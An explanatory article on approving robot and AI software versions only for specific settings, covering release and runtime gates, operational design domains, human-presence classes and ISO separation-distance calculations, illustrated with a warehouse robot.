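# Releasing robot and AI versions for some settings only: limits by environment and human presence

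## What it means to release a version for some settings only

Robots and AI models keep changing after they are put to use, and each change, such as retraining a model or fitting a longer gripper, produces a system that nobody has yet tested in exactly that form. To release a version for some settings only is to permit the changed system to run under named conditions and nowhere else. The developer of a warehouse robot might run new software in a simulator at once, allow it into a fenced cell after some weeks of tests, and wait months before allowing it into aisles where people walk, or never allow it there. A similar distinction exists for models without bodies. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI assesses the risks of models it has deployed externally, but assesses those of models it uses internally only in some cases.

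### Why approval belongs to a version and a setting together

For years the robot industry marketed safety near people as a property of the machine, and called an arm that could work beside people a "collaborative robot", or cobot. In 2025 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised ISO 10218-2, its safety standard for industrial robots as installed for a particular job, and dropped the term. The British edition, BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), uses "collaborative" only for an application, meaning the robot together with its task program, its workpieces and the equipment around it. Rosanne Jessop, who runs the safety company Pilz in Australia and New Zealand, explained in Packaging News' *What's in a name?* that a firm can put the same robot in a fenced cell or in an open space close to people.

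Whether a robot is safe around people depends on its tool and load as well as on any fence. Jasmeet Singh of the technology company Infosys told Manufacturing Dive that a robot with a sharp tool is not truly collaborative unless safeguards are in place. The BSI text contrasts a small harmful payload, such as a hot metal bolt, with a large harmless one, such as a box of paper tissues.

Safety engineers define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A robot arm's weight and speed mostly affect severity. Probability depends heavily on how many people come within reach, how often and for how long, and whether they can get out of the way, all of which vary by site. A version that drops one box in ten thousand may therefore be tolerable in an empty cell but not above a walkway. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the EU's law on machinery, includes similar factors among the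 criteria that the European Commission must weigh when it decides which categories of machine need special assessment.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on robots that run learned models, limits each claim of trustworthiness to one combination of system version, task, robot body, environment, authority and supporting evidence. A narrow industrial machine in a thoroughly tested cell can therefore justify a stronger claim than a far more capable general-purpose robot with poor monitoring.

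Taken literally, the rule would require a hundred evaluations for ten versions and ten settings, and few firms could do that many from scratch. The survey's answer is to analyse what each change affects. A small change may need only targeted regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check that nothing has broken, while a change to the robot's body or to people's exposure may call for a new evaluation of the whole system. Some evidence can be reused across robots, since what a model has learned about the meaning of words and objects may transfer from one to another, but braking, payload and contact forces are specific to each machine.

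### The basic terms

Suppose a warehouse uses a one-armed wheeled robot to move boxes. A *version* of that robot is one fixed combination of software, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), configuration and hardware that the developer tests and releases as a unit. If an engineer fits a longer gripper, the robot becomes a new version, even though its code is the same. *Physical AI* (2026), a review of AI in machines that act on the physical world, recommends a release record that links the tested configuration to its operating limits, acceptance criteria and outstanding hazards. The accompanying evidence should also include a list of what nobody tested.

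A *setting* is the set of conditions in which a version runs, including the place, the task, the people nearby and the supervision. An aisle that is locked at night with one technician watching is a different setting from the same aisle at noon with staff walking through it.

The *operational design domain*, or ODD, is the written set of operating conditions for which the developer designed an automated system. For the warehouse robot, it might specify dry, level indoor floors and a minimum level of light. The term comes from SAE J3016, a standard vocabulary for driving automation. Hawkins, in *Defining the operating environment*, says cars need such limits because cameras may work poorly in bright sunlight at a low angle, and because water or ice on the road alters the stopping distance. The setting, meaning the actual conditions around the system, can quickly stop matching the ODD. For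 example, a robot can leave its ODD while standing still if somebody switches off the lights.

A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, such as a robot's swinging arm. *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity, such as how likely the arm is to hit a worker and how bad the injury would be. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place, such as the chance that someone falls towards the arm faster than it can stop. These definitions follow ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft revision of ISO 12100, the general standard on machine risk. The wording may still change, since the German standards body lists a further draft in DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026). ISO distinguishes the residual risk left after the designer's measures from the residual risk left after the user has added more. The site has to carry out the user's measures itself, because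 a developer cannot do so from a distance.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. For the warehouse robot, the argument might be that the arm stops before it reaches anyone in aisle 4, with braking tests on that aisle's floor as evidence. The definition included the setting before anyone applied the idea to learned models. The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) definition, in *Safety Case*, includes the phrase "a given application in a given operating environment", and BSI's *Safety case* (2023) uses almost the same words for automated vehicles.

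When a system fails or leaves its permitted setting, it moves to a *fallback state*, which designers choose to keep risk low. For an arm bolted to the floor, this is often a standstill with the power off. A walking humanoid can't use that state because it falls over without power. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, built a work cell around a small humanoid and put a light curtain, a set of beams that registers anyone who crosses it, along the open side. A broken beam triggers a command to stop and stand balanced. Established methods let the researchers assess the chain from the beams to the safety controller, but not the robot's own reaction to the command. The fallback state here depends on balancing software that an update may change, and approval of the old version is little evidence that the new one will stop the robot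 safely.

### The release gate and the runtime gate

A release gate and a runtime gate keep a version within its permitted settings. A *release gate* is a decision, made before use, about whether a version may enter a setting and on what conditions. A *runtime gate* is a check during operation that allows, limits or stops an action according to the current setting. For example, at the release gate, someone might approve a new version of a robot arm for aisle 4 on night shifts, at reduced speed. If a cleaner steps into the aisle during one of those shifts, the runtime gate stops the arm.

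Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, who tried out staged upgrades on a simulated robot arm, write the release decision as a function:

$$U(\hat{c}, c, \Pi, \Gamma) \rightarrow \{\text{reject, sandbox, shadow, activate, rollback-review}\}$$

Here $\hat{c}$ is the candidate version, $c$ the version now in use, $\Pi$ the set of operating rules in force and $\Gamma$ the context, including the environment and who has authority. "Sandbox" restricts the candidate to isolated tests. "Shadow" lets the candidate receive the same inputs as the active version but control nothing. "Rollback-review" permits tentative use, provided that the earlier version can be restored or a supervisor reviews the change. Because $\Gamma$ is an input, the function can give different answers for the same candidate. In the paper's example, one version gets full activation in simulation and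 conditional activation on a real robot, but is rejected for a space that people share.

A runtime decision, unlike a release decision, is about a particular action requested now, with whoever happens to be nearby. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists four possible outcomes: allow, restrict, deny or escalate. People can spend weeks deciding on a release, but they react too slowly to prevent many collisions and losses of balance, so automatic protection has to make the fastest runtime decisions.

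Checking a system before release is not enough, because its setting can change afterward. Hawkins asks a car developer to show that the vehicle drives safely within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. Developers can test all three before release, but detection and response have to work on the road. If a developer shows only the first, a car approved for dry roads might not respond safely when it starts to rain.

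Relying on the runtime gate alone is a mistake, even with a good monitor, because engineers wrote the monitor's rules with an earlier version in mind. Qin and colleagues therefore measure policy coverage, the fraction of the new version's possible modes of action that the current rules constrain. If the new version can do something that no rule covers, the monitor cannot check it. The researchers also test whether the monitor can still recognise the new version's failures and whether the safe-stop routines still work. Physical changes cause the same problem. A heavier gripper lengthens the stopping distance, so a gate that still uses the old distance will stop the arm too late while appearing to work.

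Approval at the release gate must cover both the version and its runtime gate. The runtime gate must use the release record to determine which settings the installed version may enter. Installing an update also raises questions about both the version and the setting. The ISO draft on machine safety requires validation of any remote update that can affect safety, as well as measures to protect undetected people in or near the machine during the update.

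### Where the practice comes from

Industrial robotics contributed the fence, which sets in advance who may be near a robot. An interlocking guard enforces this limit by linking the gate in the fence to the control system. It acts as a runtime gate that checks one condition, whether the guard is closed. The dangerous functions cannot run while the guard is open, and opening it during work triggers a command for the machine to go to a safe state.

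Driverless cars could not be fenced in, so their developers wrote down the limits on where and how they could operate as an operational design domain. Fraunhofer's *Autonomous Systems on a Leash* extends the idea to mobile robots, trains and AI systems in general, and notes that driverless subways and caged robots reached high automation because their surroundings are restricted. For a mobile robot, one of the written conditions can be that no people are in the work area.

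Staged releases come from web software. In a canary release, engineers send a small share of user traffic to the new version while the old one serves everyone else. Feature flags, which are switches in the code, let engineers install a new function and turn it on later for chosen users. Robot developers can separate installing a version from permitting its use in almost the same way, by putting a candidate version on the robot's computer where it cannot send commands to the motors. They can also learn not to trust version labels. Qin and colleagues cite research that found that about a third of software library releases contained changes that break existing uses, regardless of version number.

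The rest needs adapting. The main differences that Qin and colleagues identify are these:

| Concern | Web service | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Trying old and new side by side | Split traffic between copies | One set of motors, so the candidate runs in a parallel simulator |
| Signs of trouble | Error rates and response times | Rule violations and anomalies in recorded behaviour |
| Going back | Send traffic to the old copy | Restore the old version and recheck the rules in force |
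| Sensitivity to place | Region or data centre | Simulation, real robot, or space shared with people |
| Tolerance for failure | An agreed budget of errors | Force limits and collision avoidance |

New software can be released to one per cent of users first, but a single robot has no equivalent because two versions cannot control one arm at once. An owner of a hundred robots could update just one. That would lead to fewer expected injuries across the fleet than updating all of them, but the person standing next to the updated robot would still face the full risk of the new version.

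The other difference is that a collision cannot be undone. A web company that spots a fault can return every user to the old version, and most will have lost only a few seconds. Rolling back a robot restores its software but not its physical situation. The old version may have to start with a box in mid-air and the arm stretched over an aisle, a position it might never have reached by itself. Qin and colleagues therefore require a check that recovery is possible before a version goes into use. Web teams can learn from failures among real users, but robot developers have to do much more of that learning in places where nobody can get hurt.

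### Who can hold a gate

The developer makes the first release decision by choosing which versions leave the simulator. Although it knows the software best, it often knows less than anyone else involved about the building where the robot will work. ISO 10218 accordingly treats a robot on its own as "partly completed machinery", which the European Union defines as an assembly that cannot in itself perform a specific application.

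The integrator, the firm that installs the system, adds the tool, the task program and the guards, and can apply the release gate to that particular cell. It also passes the limits on to the buyer. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* explains that, under the revised ISO 10218-2, the buyer should receive a handbook that describes the cell, its intended use and its limits. The integrator can forbid something that the developer allowed, but would need its own evidence to allow something that the developer ruled out.

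The site operator decides where people can walk, and so has most control over whether the site still matches the approved setting on a given day. The American version of the robot standard has a separate part for users of robot cells, according to ANSI, the American National Standards Institute. An operator who modifies equipment in ways that affect safety can also take on a developer's duties, because under the ISO draft such a user may count as the machine's designer.

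Regulators can also control releases, though current law leaves many updates to the companies. The European Union regulation covers digital changes under "substantial modification", but a change counts only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and it requires certain new protective measures. A planned monthly update to a robot's model therefore does not count, even if the robot then behaves very differently near people. Standards also have gaps where the public is present. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) excludes hazards that arise when the public or non-working adults have access. It also excludes the mobility of robots mounted on mobile platforms, so another standard would have to cover how the warehouse robot drives, even in a building closed to visitors.

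## Describing the settings a version is meant for

A written setting has to be exact enough that the developer, the integrator and the site operator all apply the same limit, a tester can reproduce the conditions, and software can check them. Suppose a one-armed warehouse robot (a mobile manipulator) picks boxes from shelves with a suction gripper and currently runs version 7. For version 8, the developer has retrained the software that plans the arm's movements, and the robot picks faster. The developer wants to run version 8 in a simulator, a fenced cell, an aisle with trained workers and eventually a shop floor open to the public.

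In ISO 34503, a standard for describing where automated vehicles can drive, ISO (2023) separates the ODD from two other sets of conditions. The target operational domain is the conditions where the vehicle will work, and the current operational domain is the conditions around it at this moment. For example, version 8's ODD might require a dry floor, while the target domain for aisle 4 includes puddles near the loading door on wet days. If the developer and the site operator compare the two before delivery, as ISO recommends, they can keep the robot away from the door. ISO also accepts that no practical ODD covers everything at a real site, so it asks for an objective boundary between the ODD and the target domain.

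Andreas Richter, an engineering program manager at Volkswagen, told a 2026 seminar that the industry was not always clear about the difference between "ODD" (operational design domain) and "service area", according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. A service area is a region on a map, so it does not specify whether a vehicle may drive there in fog.

### What the road schemes cover

In SAE J3016, which SAE International (2021) developed with ISO, an operational design domain (ODD) can include limits on environment, geography and time of day, as well as traffic or road features that must be present or absent. Standardland's glossary entry *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that works only inside a defined area, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. The J3016 definition does not specify which attributes to include or how to measure them.

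*Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), a British specification, filled much of that gap. It sorts attributes into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements (things that move), and gives units such as lux for light and millimetres per hour for rain. ISO 34503 uses the same three groups, and BSI (2025) has since turned the British document into a guide to the ISO standard. Scenery includes fixed objects with moving parts, such as traffic lights and opening bridges, so a warehouse's roller door would belong there too. ISO 34503 counts network connectivity as an environmental condition.

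Two of Khastgir's points also apply to warehouses. A developer who names a broad attribute includes every type of it, so an ODD that lists "floors" without exceptions includes ramps and gratings. Attributes can also depend on each other. Khastgir's example is a vehicle that may drive at 70 miles per hour in dry weather but only 40 in rain. For version 8, the arm's top speed might depend on the weight of the box.

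The six-layer model divides the surroundings more finely, into the path network and its signs, the structures alongside, temporary changes to either, moving objects, environmental conditions, and digital information. *A dynamic assessment framework for the safe performance of Sidewalk Autonomous Delivery* (Beekes, 2022) applies the model to delivery robots on pavements. Temporary changes are easy to overlook in a warehouse, where a pallet may block half an aisle for an afternoon.

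Beekes also argues that some places within an ODD are harder than others. A narrow, sloping, dusty pavement in the rain is harder than a wide, flat one in daylight, and engineers can measure the slope, friction, width, rainfall and light. The proposal is to score each location for its spatial layout ($s$), moving objects ($o$) and environment ($e$), then calculate the distance between two locations:

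$$d = \sqrt{(s_1 - s_2)^2 + (o_1 - o_2)^2 + (e_1 - e_2)^2}$$

If the distance is small, a robot that drove safely at the first location will probably do so at the second. Beekes had no trial data to confirm this, and some of the experts consulted found the attributes too generic. Combined scores can also hide why a place is difficult. A steep pavement and a slippery one might get the same spatial score, although a robot that climbs well may still skid. Moving objects were hardest to score because they change position so often. Beekes suggests measuring the clear width left on the pavement, the area objects occupy and how busy the pavement is with vulnerable road users.

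### What a robot with an arm adds

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, the July 2026 survey, ties each claim to a version, task, body, environment, authority and evidence. Because a robot arm has to touch things to do its job, unlike a car, which is supposed to avoid contact, the survey includes tools, payloads, object classes and contact modes (ways of touching something, such as gripping or pushing) in the description of the setting.

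The six parts of the claim have to stay together, because a change to one can undermine the evidence for the rest. Version 8 uses the same gripper as version 7, but the old payload limit of 8 kilograms may no longer be safe, because a faster arm may accelerate the box harder and the suction might then drop it. The evidence also depends on who has the authority to restart the robot. If a technician always looked into the aisle before restarting it during trials, those trials are weaker evidence once a manager can restart it from a remote office.

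The description should give separate speeds for the arm and the wheeled base. If the robot depends on a remote computer or a central stop signal, the description should also give the longest acceptable delay. "Supervised" is too vague an entry, since one person might be watching two robots from the aisle or twenty from another building. As the survey points out, an emergency button gives little protection if the operator lacks the information, training, access or time to use it.

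### Who may be nearby

A *human-presence class* describes who may be near the system. The warehouse could use four: nobody, trained workers, other adults such as visiting drivers, and the public including children. The class is shorthand, so the description should also record how many people there are, how close they come, what training they have, how easily they could be injured and whether they can move away. Even among trained workers, the ability to move away varies, because someone kneeling at a bottom shelf with a pallet truck behind them can't step back as quickly as someone standing in the open.

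ISO's definition of a vulnerable road user includes pedestrians, cyclists and people with disabilities or reduced mobility or orientation. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) lists children and adults separately for a shuttle bus in pedestrian areas, because "people" would hide differences that affect safety. The description of a shop needs the same distinction, because a small child may run up to the robot out of curiosity and may be too short for a sensor set up for adults to detect.

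The class should reflect the least prepared person who can get in, even if that person rarely does. If a lorry driver can reach aisle 4 through an unlocked door, "trained workers" is the wrong class. "Nobody" is the right class only if a fence or a locked door keeps people out.

A shared category can help when a robot moves between settings. *ODD Change Management*, from the German institute Fraunhofer IESE, uses the category "Humans at Risk" to compare environments, and links safety requirements to parts of the environment. Warehouse workers and pedestrians could both fall into this category. If the warehouse's owner later wanted to send a vehicle along a public road, software could identify the requirements to review. The two groups may still need different protection, and different regulations would apply on the road.

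### How much detail to include

The SACE guidance, from the University of York, divides the operating context into autonomous capabilities, an operational domain model and operating scenarios. The capabilities are the tasks that the system performs without human control. In one example, an office delivery robot carries packages, but a person has to load them safely. The domain model is like an operational design domain (ODD) but applies to any autonomous system. The scenarios describe how events unfold, such as a robot and an office worker approaching the same corner from opposite directions, a hazard that a description listing both the corridor and the worker could still miss.

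Too little detail in a description of the setting hides hazards, but Hawkins and colleagues warn that too much makes the analysis unmanageable. Ten attributes with four possible values each give more than a million combinations. Fraunhofer IESE found no guidance on how to choose the right level of detail. Osborne and Hawkins, in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, suggest starting with a coarse description that covers hours, duration, prohibited zones and broad types of object. Engineers then add detail when a design choice or safety analysis requires it.

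In Osborne and Hawkins's example, the description at first needs only the word "moisture". Once the developer has chosen the tyres and cameras, it may become clear that the danger is a wet floor, an obscured lens or both, and these need different tests. Osborne and Hawkins also propose a reduced domain model, a narrower set of conditions for when something has gone wrong. For instance, a warehouse robot that loses one camera might continue only in its brightest aisles.

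The coarse-first method saves work, but it relies on analysts noticing what the description leaves out. Osborne and Hawkins illustrate it with a robot of their own and offer it for review, so its wider usefulness is still unproven. As a safeguard, Hawkins and colleagues recommend comparing the written scenarios with records of what systems encounter in operation. The warehouse could log everything that enters aisle 4 for a month and look for anything missing from the scenarios.

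### Letting software check the description

The standards association ASAM (2025) publishes OpenODD, a format for writing an operational design domain (ODD) as structured text or a table. Engineers can write rules that include or exclude conditions, and software can convert between the two forms.

Rafie, Schindler and Rausch (2025), in *VeriODD*, built a tool that translates such descriptions into logic. It then runs a solver, a program that searches for values that make a set of statements true. The solver can check an ODD alone for contradictions or compare it with current conditions. In the researchers' example, a parking system may operate if this formula holds:

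$$(\text{length} > 12\text{ m} \wedge \text{curve}) \wedge \neg\big[(\text{puddle} \vee \text{snow}) \wedge (\text{on shoulder} \vee \text{partly in lane})\big]$$

Here $\wedge$ means "and", $\vee$ means "or" and $\neg$ means "not". A 13-metre space on a curve fails if it is covered in snow and on the shoulder of the road. The rule excludes a bad surface only when the location is also bad, so a similar snow-covered space in an acceptable location would pass. Someone who skimmed the original text might assume that snow always rules out parking. Writing the condition as logic makes it easier to spot the gap and ask whether the developer intended it.

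Rafie and colleagues checked up to 5,000 sets of current conditions against an ODD with 1,000 variables, and running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of sets. Poor data is a bigger problem than size. Because the solver searches for any values that satisfy the ODD, it can fill in a missing surface reading with a favourable one and report a pass. Engineers should therefore treat a missing reading as a failure. The solver also cannot detect when a camera system has misclassified a wet floor as dry.

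### Environment profiles

Many rules change together when a robot moves from one setting to another, so developers can group them into a profile. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, describe four:

| Profile | What changes |
|---|---|
| Simulation | Looser force limits, no human approval, more room for recovery attempts |
| Real robot | Stricter motion limits, limits specific to the hardware, rollback required |
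| Space shared with people | Approval required for some actions, restricted zones, quicker interruption |
| Testing | More logging, compulsory audit records, rollback trials |

Each of the robot's skills has tags for the profiles in which it may run. In the researchers' example, a grasping skill is tagged for simulation and for a real robot with a guard, but not for a space shared with people.

The choice of profile therefore matters a great deal. Qin and colleagues tested a simulated arm on a mobile base by introducing faults and rule violations, including people coming too close. Their system detected only 24.8 per cent of those approaches, the lowest rate among six types of violation. By design, it monitored human proximity only in the shared-space profile, one of four that the trials used equally often. A warehouse manager who chose the "real robot" profile for an aisle because it is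 usually empty would switch off the check that protects a cleaner. Qin and colleagues suggest raising the monitoring when people are expected. It would be safer to leave it on wherever a person can get in.

Checks before an action also missed 17 of 507 unauthorised actions. The researchers give the example of a skill used outside its permitted profile.

### Four settings for the warehouse robot

The developer could describe the four settings for version 8 as follows. The values are invented, and engineers would replace the speeds with ones calculated from force and distance limits.

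| Attribute | Simulator | Fenced cell | Aisle with trained workers | Shop floor open to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Digital copies of the three real sites | 6 × 5 m cell with an interlocked gate | Aisle 4, 2.4 m wide, behind badge-controlled doors | Three aisles, at least 5 m from the entrance |
| Hours | Any | 08:00–18:00 | 22:00–06:00 | 10:00–12:00 on weekdays |
| Floor | Wet and dry, level and sloping | Dry, level concrete | Dry, level concrete | Dry, level tiles without mats |
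| Light at the shelf | 20–2,000 lux | 300–600 lux | 200–600 lux | 200–2,000 lux, including low sun |
| Objects | Scanned boxes, some of them damaged | Closed boxes | Closed boxes and passing pallet trucks | Closed boxes, trolleys, bags and pushchairs |
| Payload, suction gripper | Up to 12 kg | Up to 8 kg | Up to 5 kg | Up to 2 kg, no higher than 1.2 m |
| Top speed of arm and base | 2.0 and 1.5 m/s | 2.0 m/s, base locked | 0.8 and 0.8 m/s | 0.2 and 0.3 m/s |
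| Communications | Simulated delays and dropouts | Wired stop signal | Wireless, delay under 100 ms | Wireless, delay under 100 ms, on a separate network from customers |
| Supervision | Engineer reviews the logs | Technician at the gate | One supervisor in the aisle for every two robots | One attendant within 3 m of each robot |
| Human-presence class | Nobody, though the software simulates people | Nobody while the arm has power | Trained workers, at most three | Public, including children |
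| Distance and ability to move away | Simulated people at any distance | People stay outside the fence | Workers come within reach, and some kneel at low shelves | People may touch the robot, and some may not notice it or be able to move |

The simulator has the widest ranges because a dropped box there cannot hurt anyone. The tester can use it to find out where version 8 starts to fail, but lifting 12 kilograms successfully in simulation does not give the tester permission to try it in the cell. The payload limit decreases as people come closer, since a box that slips may land on someone's foot.

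A tester can turn each row into trials. ISO calls for test scenarios inside, at and outside the boundary, partly to ensure that nobody uses a system where its developer did not intend. To test the limit on light in the aisle, the tester could try 400, 200 and 100 lux, and the robot should not operate at 100. To test the limit on people, the tester could have a fourth worker walk in.

### Common faults in written settings

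The 2026 survey rejects labels such as "indoor operation" because they leave out variables that directly affect risk. In the warehouse example, the cell, the aisle and the shop floor are all indoors. Under Khastgir's rule on broad attributes, a developer who wrote only "indoor" would also accept stairs, glass doors and crowds.

Some descriptions contain conditions that no sensor can detect. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, may miss a translucent wall or door, so Hawkins and colleagues advise recording the material. The record helps only if somebody acts on it, perhaps by covering the glass with opaque film. A camera also cannot see whether a worker has completed a training course, but a badge-controlled door can keep out workers who have not. Khastgir requires an automated vehicle to monitor the attributes of its operational design domain while it drives, but lets a safety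 operator do so during trials. If no sensor, lock or person can confirm that a condition holds, the developer should assume that it does not.

The same words can also mean different things at different sites. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International lists Hamburg, Munich, Oslo and Austin among the cities where vehicle testing is under way, and engineers in Oslo and Austin may not mean the same thing by "heavy rain". A figure in millimetres per hour would make the term precise, but the same rainfall might drain away in one city and leave standing water in another, so the description should also cover road friction and visibility.

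The phrase "trained workers" poses the same problem in warehouses, because the training could be a two-day course at one site and a ten-minute video at another. If the people in the developer's trials had taken the two-day course, the description should name that course and state how often workers must repeat it.

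## Setting limits for robots that work near people

The top speeds in the description of version 8's settings were placeholders. To replace them, an engineer must decide how the robot will protect a person who comes close, then calculate how fast it may move in each setting. ISO has published rules for doing this with a robot arm on a stable base. It is still drafting rules for robots that have to balance, and is revising its rules for robots that work among the public.

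### Four ways to share a space

ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification, was the first document to set standard safety requirements for people and industrial robots that work together. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* lists its four methods:

- *Safety-rated monitored stop*: the robot stands still with its motors powered while somebody is in its space, and the control system checks that it does not move.
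- *Hand guiding*: a person steers the arm directly.
- *Speed and separation monitoring*: the robot keeps working with people around, but slows down or stops before anyone can reach it.
- *Power and force limiting*: the robot may touch people, provided that the force and pressure stay below set limits.

Separation monitoring and force limiting need different evidence. Contact is unacceptable under separation monitoring, as *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) explains, so the developer must show that the robot always stops in time. Under force limiting, the developer must measure what happens when the robot hits someone. One robot can use more than one method. In aisle 4, version 8 could rely on separation monitoring while it drives and on a monitored stop while a worker takes a damaged box from its gripper.

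In early 2025 ISO brought these requirements into the revised ISO 10218. The revision took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). The revised standard also added new classes of robot with their own safety requirements and test methods, and cybersecurity rules for cases where an attack could affect safety. Roberta Nelson Shea, who led the ISO working group, wrote in Machine Design that the 2011 edition required just a few safety functions, while the new one requires more than 20. A safety function is a protective task that the control system performs, such as enforcing a speed limit.

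Nelson Shea expected ISO to withdraw the 2011 edition in spring 2027 and ISO/TS 15066 to become a separate standard later. For now an engineer should work from the 2025 text, although most research on separation distances still cites ISO/TS 15066.

One of the new requirements is that manufacturers explain how to make the robot's speed limit cover the combined motion of the arm and its external axes. These are extra motors that move the whole arm, for example along a rail. Version 8 has the same problem because its driving base also moves the arm. If the arm swings forward at 0.8 metres per second while the base drives forward at the same speed, the gripper approaches a worker at 1.6 metres per second.

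### Calculating the separation distance

The separation distance has to cover everything that can close the gap between the moment a person comes too near and the moment the robot stands still. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives the ISO/TS 15066 formula:

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

Suppose version 8's gripper moves towards a worker at 1.0 m/s. The control system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot then brakes evenly for 0.4 seconds.

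| Term | What it covers | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S_h$ | The person's travel until the robot has stopped | 1.6 m/s × (0.1 + 0.4) s | 0.80 m |
| $S_r$ | The robot's travel before it starts to brake | 1.0 m/s × 0.1 s | 0.10 m |
| $S_s$ | The robot's travel while it brakes | ½ × 1.0 m/s × 0.4 s | 0.20 m |
| $C + Z_d + Z_r$ | Intrusion allowance and two position uncertainties | Assumed | 0.35 m |
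| $S_p$ | Separation distance | Sum | 1.45 m |

*Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) notes that 1.6 m/s is the standard value for the person's speed when nobody measures it. That value represents walking, while ISO 13855, a standard on where to place protective sensors, uses 2.0 m/s for a hand or arm reaching towards a machine. The higher speed would raise version 8's distance to 1.65 metres.

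The factor of one half in $S_s$ comes from even braking, during which the robot's average speed is half its starting speed. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) and *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* use the same average. If the robot instead ran at full speed for the first 0.2 seconds and braked over the second 0.2, it would travel 0.30 metres rather than 0.20. It is safer to measure the stopping distance with the heaviest permitted box and the arm fully extended.

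The intrusion allowance $C$ is the distance a body part can get past the edge of the sensing field before the sensor detects it. For the light curtain in their humanoid cell, Ding and colleagues use the ISO 13855 expression $8(d - 14)$ millimetres, where $d$ is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain can detect. The allowance is zero for a curtain that detects objects 14 millimetres wide, but rises to 128 millimetres for one that detects only objects of 30 millimetres or more, because a hand can get further in before it is detected.

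$Z_d$ is the uncertainty about where the person is, and $Z_r$ is the uncertainty about where the robot is. For an industrial arm, $Z_r$ is typically about 0.1 millimetres, according to *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance*, so nearly all of the position uncertainty comes from the sensor that detects people. Version 8's driving base would increase $Z_r$ because its wheels can slip.

Published examples need checking before anyone copies them. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* calculates a separation distance of 0.236 metres, excluding sensor allowances, for a UR10e arm moving at 5 m/s. It uses a stopping time of 100 milliseconds and a stopping distance of 50 millimetres. But an arm that brakes evenly from that speed in that time travels 250 millimetres, which would bring the total to about 0.44 metres.

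### What the distance means in the aisle

The example assumes that version 8 slows by 2.5 m/s every second. If that rate stays the same at every speed $v$, the formula becomes

$$S_p = 0.51 + 0.74v + 0.2v^2$$

with distances in metres. The results are:

| Speed towards the person | Separation distance |
|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.71 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.93 m |
| 0.8 m/s | 1.23 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 1.45 m |
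| 1.6 m/s | 2.21 m |

Aisle 4 is 2.4 metres wide. If the robot takes up 0.7 metres along one shelf and a worker half a metre wide walks along the other, the gap between them is 1.2 metres. At the placeholder speed of 0.8 m/s, the robot would have to slow down or stop every time someone passed, but at 0.5 m/s it could keep working. If the arm and base both moved at 0.8 m/s in the same direction, the required separation distance would be almost the full width of the aisle.

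Each further cut in the robot's speed brings less benefit. At 0.25 m/s, the robot accounts for less than 4 centimetres of the 0.71 metres. The rest comes from the person's walking and the allowances, so a better sensor or a quicker stop would now help more than slowing the robot further.

Delay adds a lot to the distance needed between the worker and the robot. The description of aisle 4 permits a wireless delay of up to 100 milliseconds. If the stop command travelled over that link and the extra delay doubled the reaction time, the worker and the robot would together cover another 0.26 metres with the robot moving at 1.0 m/s, and the required distance would rise to 1.71 metres. A software update can also increase the distance. If version 8's retrained planner extends the arm further and the stop takes 0.5 seconds instead of 0.4, the required distance is 1.66 metres. The tester should therefore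 measure stopping time again for each version, even when the brakes have not changed.

A robot cannot rely on the formula to work beside someone who is already within reach. A worker kneeling at a low shelf half a metre from the robot is inside every distance in the table, so the robot has to stand still or meet the contact limits. A child running on the shop floor at 3 m/s would raise the required distance from 0.71 to 0.99 metres for a robot moving at 0.25 m/s.

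### Slowing down as a person approaches

Engineers usually make a robot slow down before it stops for a person, because a robot that stopped whenever anyone came within 1.45 metres would get little done in a busy aisle. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes the common three-zone arrangement. The robot runs at full speed while the person is in the green zone, slows down when they enter the yellow zone, and stops when they enter the red zone.

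*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells that change the speed continuously. A laser scanner watches an inner protective field, which ends at distance $d_0$, and a warning field around it, which ends at $d_1$. While the nearest person is at a distance $d$ between the two, the control system multiplies the normal speed by

$$s(d) = \frac{d - d_0}{d_1 - d_0}$$

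For version 8, $d_0$ could be 0.71 metres and $d_1$ 1.45 metres. With a worker 1.08 metres away, the robot would then slow to half speed, 0.5 m/s. It needs 0.93 metres at that speed, which leaves a margin of 15 centimetres.

The same researchers track where people stand in a cell and use the resulting heatmap to propose new fields. For the warehouse, such a map might show that people on a popular walkway pass through the warning field and slow the robot all day. It would not justify a shorter distance where people seldom stand, because the formula depends on how quickly somebody could arrive there.

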